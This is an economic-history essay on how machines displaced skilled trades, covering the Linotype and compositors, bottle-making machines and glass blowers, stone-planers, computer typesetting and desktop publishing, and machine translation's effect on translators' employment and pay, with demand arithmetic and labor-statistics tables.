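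The recovery depended largely on newspapers adding pages, because compositors set each page once, however many copies were printed. If publishers had instead used their savings to cut the price and sell more copies, the extra work would have gone to the pressroom. At one newspaper in Kjaer's study, the average daily issue grew from 12 pages in 1896 to 24 in 1916 and 36 in 1926. The Linotype can't have been the only reason, since faster presses and cheap paper also made large newspapers possible, and business picked up after the depression. Barnett attributes most of the early growth to the machine, but he had no way to separate these causes.

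Cheaper composition also reversed an earlier substitution. Before the Linotype, many newspapers had cut their typesetting bills by using "plate matter", articles that a supplier set once, cast as metal plates and sold to many newspapers. Editors cut the plates to fit the space they had. Plate matter had a poor reputation, and printers called it "boiler plate" and joked that such editors would "edit their papers with a saw" (Watson 2016, *History of Newspaper Syndicates*).

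Plate matter was a cheap and inferior substitute for skilled work. Barnett says its use had been growing for years because hand composition cost so much. When the Linotype made original composition cheap, most offices with machines stopped using plates entirely, which immediately gave their printers more work.

Many country newspapers kept buying ready-made material, probably because a small weekly had too little type to set to justify a machine. According to *The Era of Consolidation 1890-1920* (2016), one supplier, the Western Newspaper Union, bought out competitors between 1906 and 1910 and so gained more than 4,000 newspapers as customers for its partly printed pages. In 1917 it paid $500,000 for the plate and picture business of its last large rival.

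### Who ran the machines?

Compositors gained more from the growth in printing because they, rather than other workers, got the jobs running the machines. The International Typographical Union, to which many compositors belonged, decided early to accept the Linotype and claim the work of operating it. Its 1889 rule on the machines was that "practical printers shall be employed to run them". Local unions agreed to lower wages while their members learned to use the machines, and several of the larger ones bought or rented machines for practice. Until 1903 the union kept apprentices off the machines almost completely so that the jobs would go to displaced compositors.

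The union also advised its members not to compete with the machine by working for less. Its president estimated that this would require pay cuts of 40 to 60 percent, after which almost any unskilled job would pay better. By 1904, more than nine in ten machine operators in the union's survey were members. In the largest cities, operators earned about 20 percent more an hour than hand compositors had in 1891, and at least as much for an eight-hour day as compositors had for ten hours.

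Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, attributed this outcome to the union's strength. Barnett thought the main reason was the printers' skill. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up, and non-union offices hired printers although no rule required it. A Linotype cost nearly as much to own and maintain when running slowly as when running fast, so a slow operator was expensive. Suppose the machine costs 50 cents an hour. A printer who earns 50 cents an hour and sets 4,500 ems produces type at about 22 cents per thousand ems, while an operator who earns half as much but sets only 3,000 produces it at 25 cents.

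Barnett's argument is convincing for unskilled workers but weaker for women who already knew the trade. Women made up only about 5 percent of machine operators, compared with 15 percent of printers and compositors, and he takes this as a sign that employers didn't want to replace men with cheaper female labor. But male printers had long kept women out of newspaper composing rooms. Wright describes an 1886 contest in Boston where three women set type faster than any of the men who had competed the day before, at a time when women typically earned 25 to 50 percent less for similar work. In Melbourne, according to the Old Treasury Building, the unions demanded that only men who were already indentured printers use the machines. So the union probably affected who got the new jobs, even if employers would have wanted trained printers anyway.

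### The compositors who did not recover

Many older compositors benefited little when the jobs returned. They could not operate the machine fast enough, and years of setting plain text had left them unprepared for other branches of printing. Barnett reports that some moved to small towns that the Linotype had not yet reached and others left the trade. A few groups rented premises and sold hand-set type to publishers below the union price, or started small newspapers.

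The union paid no unemployment benefit and instead shared out the remaining work. In several cities it limited members to five days a week so that substitutes could work the other days. This helped younger men who were waiting for business to revive, but the number of offices where an older man could still set type by hand kept falling.

Most of the later growth in employment went to people other than those who had lost their jobs. Younger printers moved to the machines from other branches of the trade, and Barnett found that newcomers filled most of the jobs they left. As at the telephone exchanges, older workers had the most trouble finding new work, but Barnett gives no count of them, so the size of their loss is unknown. People who entered typesetting later did better than the girls who missed out on switchboard jobs, because they joined a growing trade with shorter hours.

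### How much does demand have to grow?

Employment equals the amount produced multiplied by the labor needed to produce each unit. If a machine cuts that labor by three quarters, output has to quadruple for employment to stay the same. Whether buyers will want that much more depends on how far the price falls and how sensitive demand is to price.

If labor was half the cost of the product, saving three quarters of the labor cost lowers the price by at most 37.5 percent, even if the machine is free, wages don't change and competition makes sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers. Elasticity here is the percentage rise in sales from a 1 percent price cut, and a fall of 37.5 percent is equivalent to about 47 successive cuts of 1 percent. For sales to quadruple, each cut has to raise them by about 3 percent, so the elasticity must be near 3.

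More generally, if labor was a share s of the cost and the machine leaves a fraction r of the labor, the elasticity needed is ln(1/r) divided by −ln(1 − s(1 − r)). For a machine that saves three quarters of the labor, this gives:

| Labor's share of the cost | Largest possible fall in price | Elasticity needed to keep employment level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 19% | 6.7 |
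| 10% | 7.5% | 18 |

Barnett pointed out that the price of a product nearly always falls by a smaller percentage than its labor cost does, because the buyer still pays for materials and now also for the machine.

Typesetting could recover despite this arithmetic because publishers, not readers, bought set type. Typesetters' wages were a small part of what readers paid, which also covered paper, reporting and delivery, but they were most of what publishers paid for hand-set type. The Linotype therefore greatly lowered the price of typesetting for publishers, who decided how many pages to fill.

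The machine also replaced only part of the printers' work. In 1896 it set almost only news text, while printers still read proofs, set advertisements and assembled the pages. The New York offices therefore needed 36 percent fewer printers, rather than 75 percent fewer. If the number of printers rises in proportion to the number of pages, output had to grow by only 56 percent to restore all the jobs. A newspaper that grew from ten pages to sixteen would have needed at least as many printers as before, so a recovery within about five years is believable.

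The price of stone fell about as much as the price in the example, but stonecutting jobs did not recover. Barnett reports that planing machines helped to lower the price of Bedford limestone in Chicago from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, a fall of 39 percent. But builders were turning to concrete and terra-cotta, and the output of exterior building stone did not rise. Planers and other new tools probably displaced about half of the country's stonecutters in the fifteen years to 1915.

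### When demand stops keeping up

Even where demand responds, the response may not last. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) examines American cotton cloth, steel and cars over periods of up to two centuries. In all three industries, employment rose for decades, even while output per worker was rising fast, but employment later fell. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton cloth rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor.

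Bessen explains the reversal by supposing that people have many possible uses for a product and buy it for every use worth more than its price. When cloth is expensive, they buy one set of clothes. A lower price makes a second set worthwhile, and eventually curtains. At high prices many uses are still waiting, so a small price cut raises sales a lot. Once people have enough clothes and curtains, a further cut adds very little. Bessen's rough estimates of elasticity at the beginning and end of each period fit this pattern:

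| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In his model, labor is the only cost, so employment rises with productivity whenever elasticity is above 1. A 1 percent rise in output per worker increases employment by about 1.13 percent if elasticity is 2.13, but reduces it by 0.98 percent if elasticity is 0.02. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused part of the decline after the mid-1990s.

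Faster technical progress therefore does not always speed up job loss, and it creates jobs sooner while demand is elastic enough. But the three industries all became enormous, so they are not a random sample, and their early growth may make strong demand look more common than it is. Barnett could confidently attribute a considerable rise in output to lower costs for only one of the four machines in his book, the Linotype. He also pointed out that demand must grow while the machine is spreading if workers already in the trade are to keep their jobs.

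Growth in demand adds jobs only if the product still needs human work. Each extra newspaper page, for example, needed a Linotype operator to set the type. According to Bessen, complete automation of an occupation has been rare. He traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation.

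## Why did a far cheaper bottle machine take more than a decade to displace glass blowers?

American factories made about twice as many bottles in 1917 as in 1905, so glass blowers, like the compositors before them, worked in a growing market. But the Owens bottle machine saved far more labor than the Linotype. In 1906 the company behind it put the labor cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents by machine and $1.47 by hand. Even so, Barnett estimates that 4,000 skilled bottle workers remained in 1917, down from about 10,000 in 1905.

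Owens bottles were also better than hand-blown ones because they varied less in weight and capacity, which mattered for automatic filling and for the laws on measures. The case therefore can't show whether buyers accept inferior work, but it tests whether a very large saving is enough to cause a fast collapse.

### From the blowpipe to the Owens machine

Bottle blowers worked in a "shop" of three skilled men and four boys. A blower gathered a lump of molten glass on the end of a pipe, lowered it into an iron mold and blew until the glass filled the mold. Another man shaped the neck, while the boys opened molds, cleaned pipes and carried bottles. In *The Passing of the Glass Blower*, Wheeler (1911) remembered the blower as the "aristocrat" of the labor world. In 1905 blowers earned about seven dollars a day, three or four times as much as an unskilled laborer.

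Semi-automatic machines began to spread in 1898. A skilled man still gathered the glass, but compressed air did the blowing. Two men with a machine could make 4,300 quart fruit jars a day, while three hand blowers made 3,600. By 1905 about 250 of these machines were doing the work of 1,500 blowers. Almost nobody had to leave the trade, because the machines could make only wide-mouthed jars and bottles, and demand for other kinds was growing fast. The number of hand blowers rose from about 6,000 to 9,000 in those eight years.

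The Owens machine did not need a gatherer. *Productivity of Labor in the Glass Industry* (Stern, 1927) describes a rotating ring of arms that passed over a pot of molten glass. Each arm dipped a mold into the glass, sucked up enough for one bottle, and finished the bottle before returning to the pot. An unskilled attendant watched the machine for 20 cents an hour.

### Four reasons for the delay

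The first Owens machines went into regular use in 1905, but in 1909 all the Owens machines in the country could make only about an eighth of its bottles. Barnett gives four reasons why the older methods lasted so long.

The first reason is that the Owens company would not sell the machine to everyone. It made some bottles itself and licensed selected manufacturers, each for particular kinds of bottle. This concentrated production of each kind in a few large factories, so a hand factory closer to the customer could often still compete. The license holders also preferred a good profit on part of the market to a price war for all of it.

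As a result, bottle buyers did not receive most of the saving. Barnett estimates that the price of Owens-made bottles fell by only about 15 percent from 1905 to 1914. According to Stern, the average price of all bottles in 1904 was $2.80 a gross. If beer bottles cost about that much, a 15 percent cut saved the buyer 42 cents a gross, while the manufacturer saved $1.37 in labor, before paying for the machine. This shows that a substitute can greatly reduce production costs without greatly reducing the price. The slow decline of hand blowing is weak evidence against the idea that buyers move quickly to a much cheaper product, because nobody offered them one.

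Many buyers also wanted a bottle of their own design, because its shape and markings advertised the contents. The Owens machine suited long runs of identical bottles, so small special orders stayed with the older methods. Those orders declined as buyers accepted standard bottles and relied on the label for advertising.

Manufacturers without a license improved their semi-automatic machines. From 1906 they added a device that cut off the right amount of glass, which eliminated the need for one of the two skilled men and nearly halved the labor cost. Around 1908 they began to use machines for narrow-mouthed bottles. These machines needed three men at first, but by 1917 almost every semi-automatic machine needed only one.

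Finally, engineers had to adapt the Owens machine to each kind of bottle. It made heavy bottles well from the start, but until 1912 most prescription bottles, about a quarter of all bottles, were still hand-blown. The machine could make them satisfactorily by 1915.

Stern blames the slow spread mainly on the restrictive licenses and the high cost of installation, and believes that without the restrictions the machine would have displaced the older methods at once. This can't be right for small bottles, which the machine could not yet make. The timing of the job losses also suggests that the machine spread as it was adapted to more kinds of bottles. The workforce in union factories fell from 9,627 in 1907 to 7,005 in 1909, when the machine was taking over heavy bottles and the trade was depressed. It then recovered slightly and did not fall again until after 1913, when the machine began making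 small, light bottles. Licensing probably mattered more for beer bottles, which hand factories were still making years after the machine could make them.

### Which machine displaced the blowers?

Barnett's figures suggest that the Owens machine directly replaced fewer blowers than its reputation implies. Factories made about 12 million gross of bottles in 1905, mostly by hand, and about 24 million in 1917, roughly half of them on Owens machines. The older methods therefore still produced about 12 million gross in 1917, but with 4,000 skilled workers instead of 10,000.

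Improved semi-automatic machines can account for the whole difference. One operator made as many bottles as four hand blowers, so the 2,000 operators and 2,000 hand blowers of 1917 could do the work of 10,000 blowers. On this rough count, the Owens machine supplied the growth in the market, and the existing jobs were lost to semi-automatic machines, which offered a much smaller saving. But the effects are hard to separate, because competition from the Owens machine gave other manufacturers a strong reason to improve their own machines. Without the Owens machine, they would also have needed more workers to meet growing demand.

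The blowers' union accepted semi-automatic machines because they at least employed skilled men, usually former blowers. It also agreed to lower pay for hand-blowing the kinds of bottles that the Owens machine could make. By 1912 the piece rate for beer bottles had fallen by more than a third, but Barnett found that the cuts saved hardly any jobs. Even if the whole labor cost of $1.47 had fallen by a third, it would still have been almost ten times the Owens machine's. Hand blowers earned about $6 a day in 1917, a dollar less than in 1905, although hourly union rates in general had risen by 27 percent over about the same period.

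### A smaller saving that spread faster

From about 1917, manufacturers could buy devices that fed molten glass into a bottle machine and made the gatherer unnecessary. A machine with a feeding device made about twice as many bottles as the best semi-automatic, and its attendant earned little more than an unskilled laborer. The saving was much smaller than the Owens machine offered over hand blowing, but Barnett says factories had fully adopted the devices within five years. The number of semi-automatic machines under union control fell from 428 in 1917 to 72 in 1924, and almost all of the drop came after 1919.

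Manufacturers could adopt feeding devices quickly partly because several companies supplied them, and the devices worked with any standard bottle machine. Manufacturers could convert a semi-automatic machine instead of replacing it. Semi-automatic machines could already make many kinds of bottle, so there was probably less to adapt. *Making Glass Bottles* reports that even the Owens company became a leading licensee of one feeder in 1920, after its founder had turned down the rights.

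Prohibition began in January 1920, in the middle of this change, and Barnett thinks it reduced bottle production by a quarter. It can't explain the losses before 1917, and it explains little of the later decline in semi-automatic machines. There were 417 in 1919, so losing a quarter of their work would have left about 313, far more than the 72 that remained in 1924.

The fall in production may also have been smaller or shorter than Barnett thought. He estimated production at 18 million gross in 1924 without census figures for the years just before. The census figures in Stern show 22.3 million gross in 1919, 28.4 million in 1923 and 26.0 million in 1925. So semi-automatic machines were disappearing while the total market was larger than before Prohibition.

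### The stone-planer

Stoneyards could also freely buy their new machine, the stone-planer, which smoothed building stone and cut moldings. An average machine did the work of seven or eight stonecutters. Barnett says stoneyards fully adopted it in about seven years, although in his chapter on the machine he dates its introduction from 1900 to 1915.

The country had between 20,000 and 25,000 stonecutters in 1900. By 1915 about 1,000 planers were doing the work of 7,000 to 8,000 of them, and other new tools brought the total to at least 10,000. Barnett treats this potential displacement as actual because output did not grow to offset it. In and around New York the number of stonecutters fell by about half, from 2,100 in 1900 to 1,000 in 1910, but over ten years rather than five. The planer could not carve, and small pieces were cheaper to cut by hand, so stonecutters kept some work even where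 the planer was adopted quickly.

Some local unions tried to keep the planer out. Chicago's union stopped every planer in the city in June 1899, but only until a strike the following year. The St. Louis union kept planers out until 1915 with help from other building trades. In most places these bans failed because contractors could have the stone planed at the quarry and shipped in.

### Barnett's five factors

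Barnett compared the Linotype, the planer and the bottle machines, and found five factors that determine how much skilled work a machine displaces:

1. The speed at which the machine comes into use. This ranged from about five years for feeding devices to more than a decade for the Owens machine.
2. How easily workers can move within the trade. Many fruit-jar blowers could not make beer bottles, and others would not leave their home town. Employers complained of a shortage of blowers even during the heaviest losses, and they trained apprentices while experienced men were out of work.
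3. How much the machine lowers the price, and how much more people then buy. This helped compositors but not blowers, because a bottle is a small part of the price of its contents and cheaper bottles sell few extra drinks. Barnett attributes most of the growth in bottles to a new preference for food and drink in glass, which people thought more sanitary.
4. The number of hand workers that one machine worker can replace. This was four for the semi-automatic bottle machine, eight for the planer and eighteen for the latest Owens machine.
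5. How useful the old skill is at the new machine. Semi-automatic machines needed some of a blower's skill, and their operators soon earned as much as blowers. The Owens machine needed none of it.

A narrower wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers also helped experienced men get the new jobs. By 1917 unskilled laborers earned about half as much as blowers, a much larger share than in 1905, so employers were willing to pay a little extra for experienced men to tend the feeding devices. About a third of the 2,000 semi-automatic machine operators of 1917 got jobs tending them.

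Barnett thought displacement depended most on how many workers a machine replaces and how quickly it spreads to different products. The history of the semi-automatic machine supports the second factor. It displaced almost nobody while it could make only wide-mouthed jars, but many blowers once it could also make narrow-mouthed bottles. Four kinds of machine are too few to measure how much each factor contributes, especially since several factors changed together.

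### Was it ever catastrophic?

In 1878, the economist J. S. Nicholson proposed a "law of continuity", under which manufacturers adopt radical inventions gradually, mainly out of inertia, and large changes tend to give way to small improvements. Barnett found little sign of inertia. Machines that any manufacturer could buy or lease usually spread within five to ten years. Longer delays came from patent restrictions and from the time needed to improve the machines and adapt them to more products.

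Barnett also saw that a slow change may not reduce the total harm. Retirement can absorb much of the loss only if employers stop training newcomers and displaced workers can move into vacancies elsewhere in the trade. If employers keep training apprentices, the delay protects some older workers while younger ones learn a skill they will soon be unable to sell. Barnett thought an earlier change in the bottle trade's apprenticeship rules would have kept at least a thousand men out of a shrinking occupation.

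He still concluded that the introduction of machinery is "rarely, if ever, catastrophic". That is a fair description of how the Owens machine spread across the whole bottle trade, but his own figures also show very rapid losses. The workforce in union factories fell by 36 percent in two years, from 7,703 in March 1913 to 4,941 in March 1915. By 1917 about 4,000 skilled workers were left, 48 percent fewer than in 1913, which is almost enough to count as abrupt displacement.

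For hand blowers alone, the loss was abrupt. The union's figures imply that there were about 6,500 in 1911, and only 2,000 remained in 1917, with most of the fall after 1913. Semi-automatic operators, many of them former blowers, then suffered a similar loss. The number of semi-automatic machines fell by 83 percent in the five years to 1924, when only about 300 operators were left. Local losses could be even more sudden, because a factory usually changed over completely, and sometimes every hand blower in a town lost the work at once.

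Total employment in the industry barely reflects this, because it combines skilled blowers with machine attendants, packers and the boys who had served the blowers. Stern's census figures show 28,370 workers making bottles and jars in 1899 and 21,704 in 1925, a fall of 24 percent while output more than tripled. By 1924 nine-tenths of the 8,000 or more helpers' jobs of 1905 had gone too. The share of all glassworkers who were under 16 had already fallen from 23 percent in 1880 to 10 percent in 1904, when the bottle machine had barely arrived, although Stern gives its inventor, Michael Owens, much of the credit for ending child labor in the industry.

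## How did computers and desktop publishing end typesetting as a trade?

Unlike the glass blowers, American compositors kept their trade through the first half of the twentieth century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (1970) estimates that about 191,000 skilled workers had composing room jobs in 1968, nearly half of all printing craftsmen. That count includes proofreaders and page assemblers as well as typesetters.

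Two changes ended the trade. From the 1960s, newspapers and printers replaced cast metal type with film and computers. From 1985, desktop publishing let writers and designers lay out their own pages on a personal computer.

### From metal to film

Photocomposition, also called phototypesetting, kept the Linotype's keyboard but replaced casting with photography. As the operator typed, the machine photographed each character from a small negative onto film or paper. Someone then developed the film or paper and assembled the columns into pages.

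Some machines that set type in metal or on film read punched paper tape, so one person could type the text and another could run the machine. A compositor's apprenticeship generally took six years, but a tape operator only had to be an expert typist and train for about a year. Operators still had to decide where to end each line and how to hyphenate words, but by the late 1960s computers were beginning to do that.

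The Bureau expected the amount of printing to grow during the 1970s and the number of compositors to fall slowly. It estimated that retirements and deaths would create about 4,000 vacancies a year. But only 3,900 apprentices were registered, and training took six years, so about 650 would finish each year, or somewhat more if many got credit for earlier experience. Other people learned the work informally, but the trade was probably already training too few people to replace those who left, while nearly all newspapers still used casting machines.

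### Lifetime jobs in New York

The New York Times first aimed to computerize its typesetting in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). It had to wait because the city's printers belonged to Big Six, a powerful local of the International Typographical Union. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) recounts that the printers' strike in the winter of 1962–63 closed seven newspapers for 114 days and helped put four of them out of business.

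Big Six had a much weaker position by May 1974, when it struck the Daily News and discovered that the newspaper could print two million copies a day without its printers, according to History of Information. That July the union agreed to let the Times, the Daily News and other newspapers automate typesetting in return for guaranteed jobs for 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported. A printer whose account appears on the website History Matters said the guarantee would continue after the contract expired, for as long as the printers wanted to work.

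The Times printed its last Linotype issue on July 2, 1978, and changed to photocomposition the next day. The work of casting lines ended there overnight, but the workers kept their jobs under a guarantee. A publisher bound by such a guarantee can reduce its staff only by leaving vacancies unfilled or offering buyouts. It is unclear how many of the 1,785 workers with the guarantee took a buyout.

Much of the job loss fell on later entrants. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) follows five groups of New York workers, including printers, from the mid-1950s. It finds that their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving such jobs for future generations.

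### Dismissal in London

British newspaper workers got no such bargain in 1986. Rupert Murdoch's company News International, which owned The Times, The Sunday Times, the Sun and the News of the World, had secretly built a printing plant at Wapping in East London. Its computer system let journalists enter their articles directly, so nobody had to retype them.

About 5,500 employees went on strike on January 24, 1986. The company dismissed them without redundancy pay, according to MayDay Rooms' *The Sack*. At Wapping, 670 new printers did the work of 6,800 people, according to *The Wapping Dispute*, a history from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. Members of the electricians' union ran the new plant, and the strike ended after a year with the print unions close to bankruptcy (Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*).

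Computer typesetting can explain only part of the fall from 6,800 workers to 670, a loss of 90 percent almost overnight. Some of the reduction came from using fewer people for work that the computers did not do. The strikers included machine-room staff, clerks and some journalists as well as compositors. News International also dismissed drivers and replaced rail distribution with a private fleet of vans. Labour Affairs' *The Wapping Dispute* (2018) says this broke the unions' old working practices in distribution.

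Whether existing workers kept their jobs depended on more than the technology. Union weakness isn't the whole explanation either, because Big Six won its guarantee even after the Daily News had shown that it could publish without its printers. News International had a finished plant and a replacement workforce before the dispute began, so it had less reason to pay for the unions' consent. British law also helped the company by letting courts seize the assets of unions that continued unlawful sympathy action, which they did.

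### Was desktop publishing cheap but inferior?

Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who produced a pasted-up version. The designer marked changes and sent it back for correction. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) explains that software let designers make these changes themselves and see the result at once. If a typesetter returned each set of corrections the next day, three rounds would take three days, while a designer with a computer might finish them in an afternoon.

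Apple's LaserWriter printer and Aldus's page-layout program PageMaker, both released in 1985, made desktop publishing popular. The printer cost $6,995, much less than a professional typesetting machine. If a typesetter charged $50 a page, and the printer, computer and software together cost $11,000, the equipment would pay for itself after 220 pages, or just over a year of a four-page weekly newsletter. If each page also took an hour of an employee's time at $15, it would take about 314 pages, or eighteen months. Regular customers could therefore save a lot, but an office that needed one brochure a year had little reason to buy the equipment.

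Early laser printing was clearly worse than professional typesetting. The LaserWriter printed 300 dots per inch, while professional machines commonly printed 1,270 or more, so small letters from a laser printer had visibly rough edges. Many of the new users also knew little about spacing or choosing typefaces, which better printers could not correct.

The gap in sharpness almost disappeared within a year or two for customers who used a service bureau. They could lay out a page on their own computer, check it on a laser printer, and pay the bureau to print the same file on a professional machine. Ordinary office printers reached 600 dots per inch in the early 1990s, about seven years after the LaserWriter, and that was good enough for most everyday documents.

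No good figures show which customers switched first, but it was probably those who needed the least quality. Rough letters were good enough for newsletters, price lists and internal reports. Some of these customers had been using a typewriter, so their switch took no work from a typesetter. Magazines, book publishers and advertisers had more reason to wait until they could get professional output from desktop files. If customers switched in this order, desktop publishing is evidence that some buyers accept worse work when it is cheap and fast. It is much weaker evidence that inferior output destroyed the trade, because the more demanding customers could switch without accepting rougher type.

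### Half the jobs in three decades

The official counts use different occupational categories, so they do not form a continuous series:

| Year | Workers | Whom the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 191,000 | Composing room workers, including proofreaders |
| 2002 | 89,370 | Prepress workers, including camera operators and photoengravers |
| 2020 | 8,200 | Desktop publishers |
| 2025 | 4,600 | Desktop publishers |

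The 2002 figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, is 53 percent below the 1968 figure, an average fall of about 2.2 percent a year. That is much slower than the 13 percent a year that would count as abrupt. The number of typesetters must have fallen faster, because the 2002 category also includes other trades.

Retirements and deaths could have accounted for much of this loss. The Bureau expected them to create 4,000 vacancies a year, equal to 2.1 percent of the 1968 workforce. If people had kept leaving at that rate and employers had hired nobody, about 93,000 workers would have remained in 2002. But employers did hire some people, and the number of typesetters fell further than these figures show, so other workers must have changed jobs, taken buyouts or lost their jobs.

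The number of compositors seems to have fallen fastest after 1980. Leon (1982), in *Occupational winners and losers*, lists the ten larger occupations that lost at least 60,000 workers between 1972 and 1980. The list includes telephone operators but not compositors, who therefore probably lost well under half their number in those eight years. Carey (1981), in *Occupational employment growth through 1990*, still expected slow growth in the printing trades as a whole, but Mark (1987), in *Technological change and employment*, wrote that the number of compositors and typesetters had "declined sharply".

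Trade shops, the specialist firms that set type and prepared plates for printers, had about 70,000 employees in 1987 and 25,000 at some point after 1998, according to the printing-industry website WhatTheyThink. The average loss was therefore less than 10 percent a year, although employment could have halved within some five-year period. These figures suggest that jobs disappeared gradually nationwide, although the workers at Wapping lost theirs abruptly.

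Mark also reports that few employees in the industries the Bureau studied lost their jobs because of new technology. Employers more often gave advance notice, retrained people or moved them to other work. This finding may be too favorable, because the Bureau visited leading firms, which may have handled change better than others. It also covers 35 industries, so it doesn't show how many typesetters were dismissed.

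Typesetters who stayed in similar work may have lost pay. In 1968 the union minimum for a hand compositor at a big-city newspaper averaged $4.40 an hour, or more than $27 in 2010 prices. The median desktop publisher earned $17.60 an hour in May 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers*. This comparison probably exaggerates the fall, since it compares union members in large cities with all desktop publishers nationwide.

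### Why more printing did not save the trade

After 1897, cheaper typesetting led newspapers to add pages, and compositors set them. Demand for print grew again in the early years of desktop publishing. Employment in commercial printing rose from under 600,000 in about 1987 to nearly 830,000 in mid-1998, according to WhatTheyThink. But typesetters gained little from the extra pages, because designers, writers and office staff could now set them.

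The earlier demand calculation must therefore also include the share of the labor that typesetters do. Suppose the number of pages rises by 40 percent and the labor per page falls by half. If typesetters still do all the work, their employment falls by 30 percent. If they do only a fifth of it, their employment falls by 86 percent, and the number of pages would have to rise to ten times its original level to prevent any job loss.

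Telephone callers had similarly taken over part of the operator's work by dialing for themselves, though AT&T rather than its customers decided when. The typographical union had secured the Linotype jobs for its members, but it had no such control over a computer on a designer's desk at another company.

Bessen finds the same pattern across narrowly defined US occupations. From 1980 to 2013, employment grew about 1.7 percent a year faster in occupations with average computer use than in those with none. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more. These correlations don't prove that computers moved work from one occupation to another, but they fit what happened to typesetters and designers.

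Some typesetters became desktop publishers. Bessen, who wrote an early desktop publishing program, recalls in Boston University's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many learned the computer skills to do so, but he gives no number. Not all the new jobs in graphic design came from typesetting, because design was already growing before PageMaker existed. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) counts 119,000 commercial and graphic artists and designers in 1979 and 133,000 in 1982.

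Desktop publishing jobs then declined too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 8,200 desktop publishers in 2020 and projected a decline to 7,200 by 2030, partly because graphic designers, web designers and editors were doing more of the work themselves. The Bureau later counted 4,600, a fall of 44 percent in about five years.

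## What has machine translation done to translators' jobs and pay?

Typesetters lost work partly because customers could do it themselves on a computer. Translators have faced something similar since 2006, when Google launched a free service that turned foreign text into rough English within seconds. Machine translation was clearly worse than professional translation for many years, whereas dial telephones, Linotypes and Owens machines did their work about as well as people, or better. Translation is therefore a more direct test of whether buyers accept inferior work because it is cheap and fast.

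### Three generations of software

Google Translate began as a statistical system, which used large numbers of human-translated texts to calculate which phrase in one language most often matched a phrase in the other. Such systems usually conveyed the gist but could be clumsy. In 2014, for example, Microsoft's Bing Translator turned the Spanish for "women's clothing" into "clothes female", according to *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018).

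Neural translation, which Google introduced in 2016, processes a whole sentence before choosing words, so its translations read more smoothly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best BLEU score for English to German at an annual research workshop rose from 15.7 to 28.3 as researchers moved to statistical and then neural methods. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, but not how much correction the output needs.

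Large language models such as ChatGPT, released in November 2022, are the third generation of machine translation. The older systems needed a lot of translated text for each pair of languages. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) explains that a language model can translate reasonably well with much less, as long as its training data include both languages. A customer can also tell it to use a certain tone or keep to a list of technical terms.

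Raw machine translation was almost free and nearly instant from the start, so later generations mainly changed its quality, and therefore the cost of checking it. Suppose a translator charges 20 cents a word and finishes 2,500 words a day. A 10,000-word manual then costs $2,000 and takes four days. If correcting a statistical draft takes as long as translating from scratch, a buyer who needs an accurate manual saves nothing by starting with the machine. If correcting a neural draft takes half as long and the translator charges for the time, the buyer pays $1,000 and waits two days. A buyer who only wants a rough idea of what the manual covers would use the free draft uncorrected in either case.

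### Twenty years of free translation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Its employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but the bureau publishes a separate estimate that includes them.

| | Employees | Employees' median pay | All jobs, including self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 | $33,860 | – |
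| 2016 | – | $46,120 | 68,200 |
| 2018 | 57,140 | $49,930 | – |
| 2023 | 51,560 | $57,090 | 78,300 |
| 2025 | 52,060 | $60,170 | 73,900 |

The employee counts come from four Bureau of Labor Statistics sources: *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, the May 2018 survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and the May 2025 table (2026). The totals for 2016 and 2023 come from Slator, a language-industry news site, and the 2025 total comes from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*.

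The number of employees more than doubled between 2004 and 2018. Michigan Public (2024) reports that interpreting and translating jobs grew 49.4 percent from 2008 to 2018. During most of that decade, anyone with an internet connection could get an inferior translation instantly and for free. This is strong evidence that a very large price gap and a short turnaround are not enough to make an occupation collapse.

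The total number of jobs was still 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2016, when neural translation arrived. Someone who believes the claim could argue for starting the test in 2016, because earlier statistical output was too poor to count as a usable substitute. The number of employees was 9 percent lower in 2025 than in 2018, but sampling error alone could make the 2018 figure too high or too low by about 4,400, which is most of the difference.

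The bigger weakness of these counts is that growth in interpreting may hide losses in translation. Suppose half of the 57,140 employees in 2018 were translators. If the number of interpreters stayed the same through 2025, translator jobs fell by 18 percent. If interpreter jobs grew by 10 percent, translator jobs fell by 28 percent. Translator jobs could have halved only if interpreter jobs grew by about a third. That is a lot of growth for seven years that included a pandemic, but the Bureau expects video calls to increase demand for sign language interpreters.

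### The jobs that employers did not add

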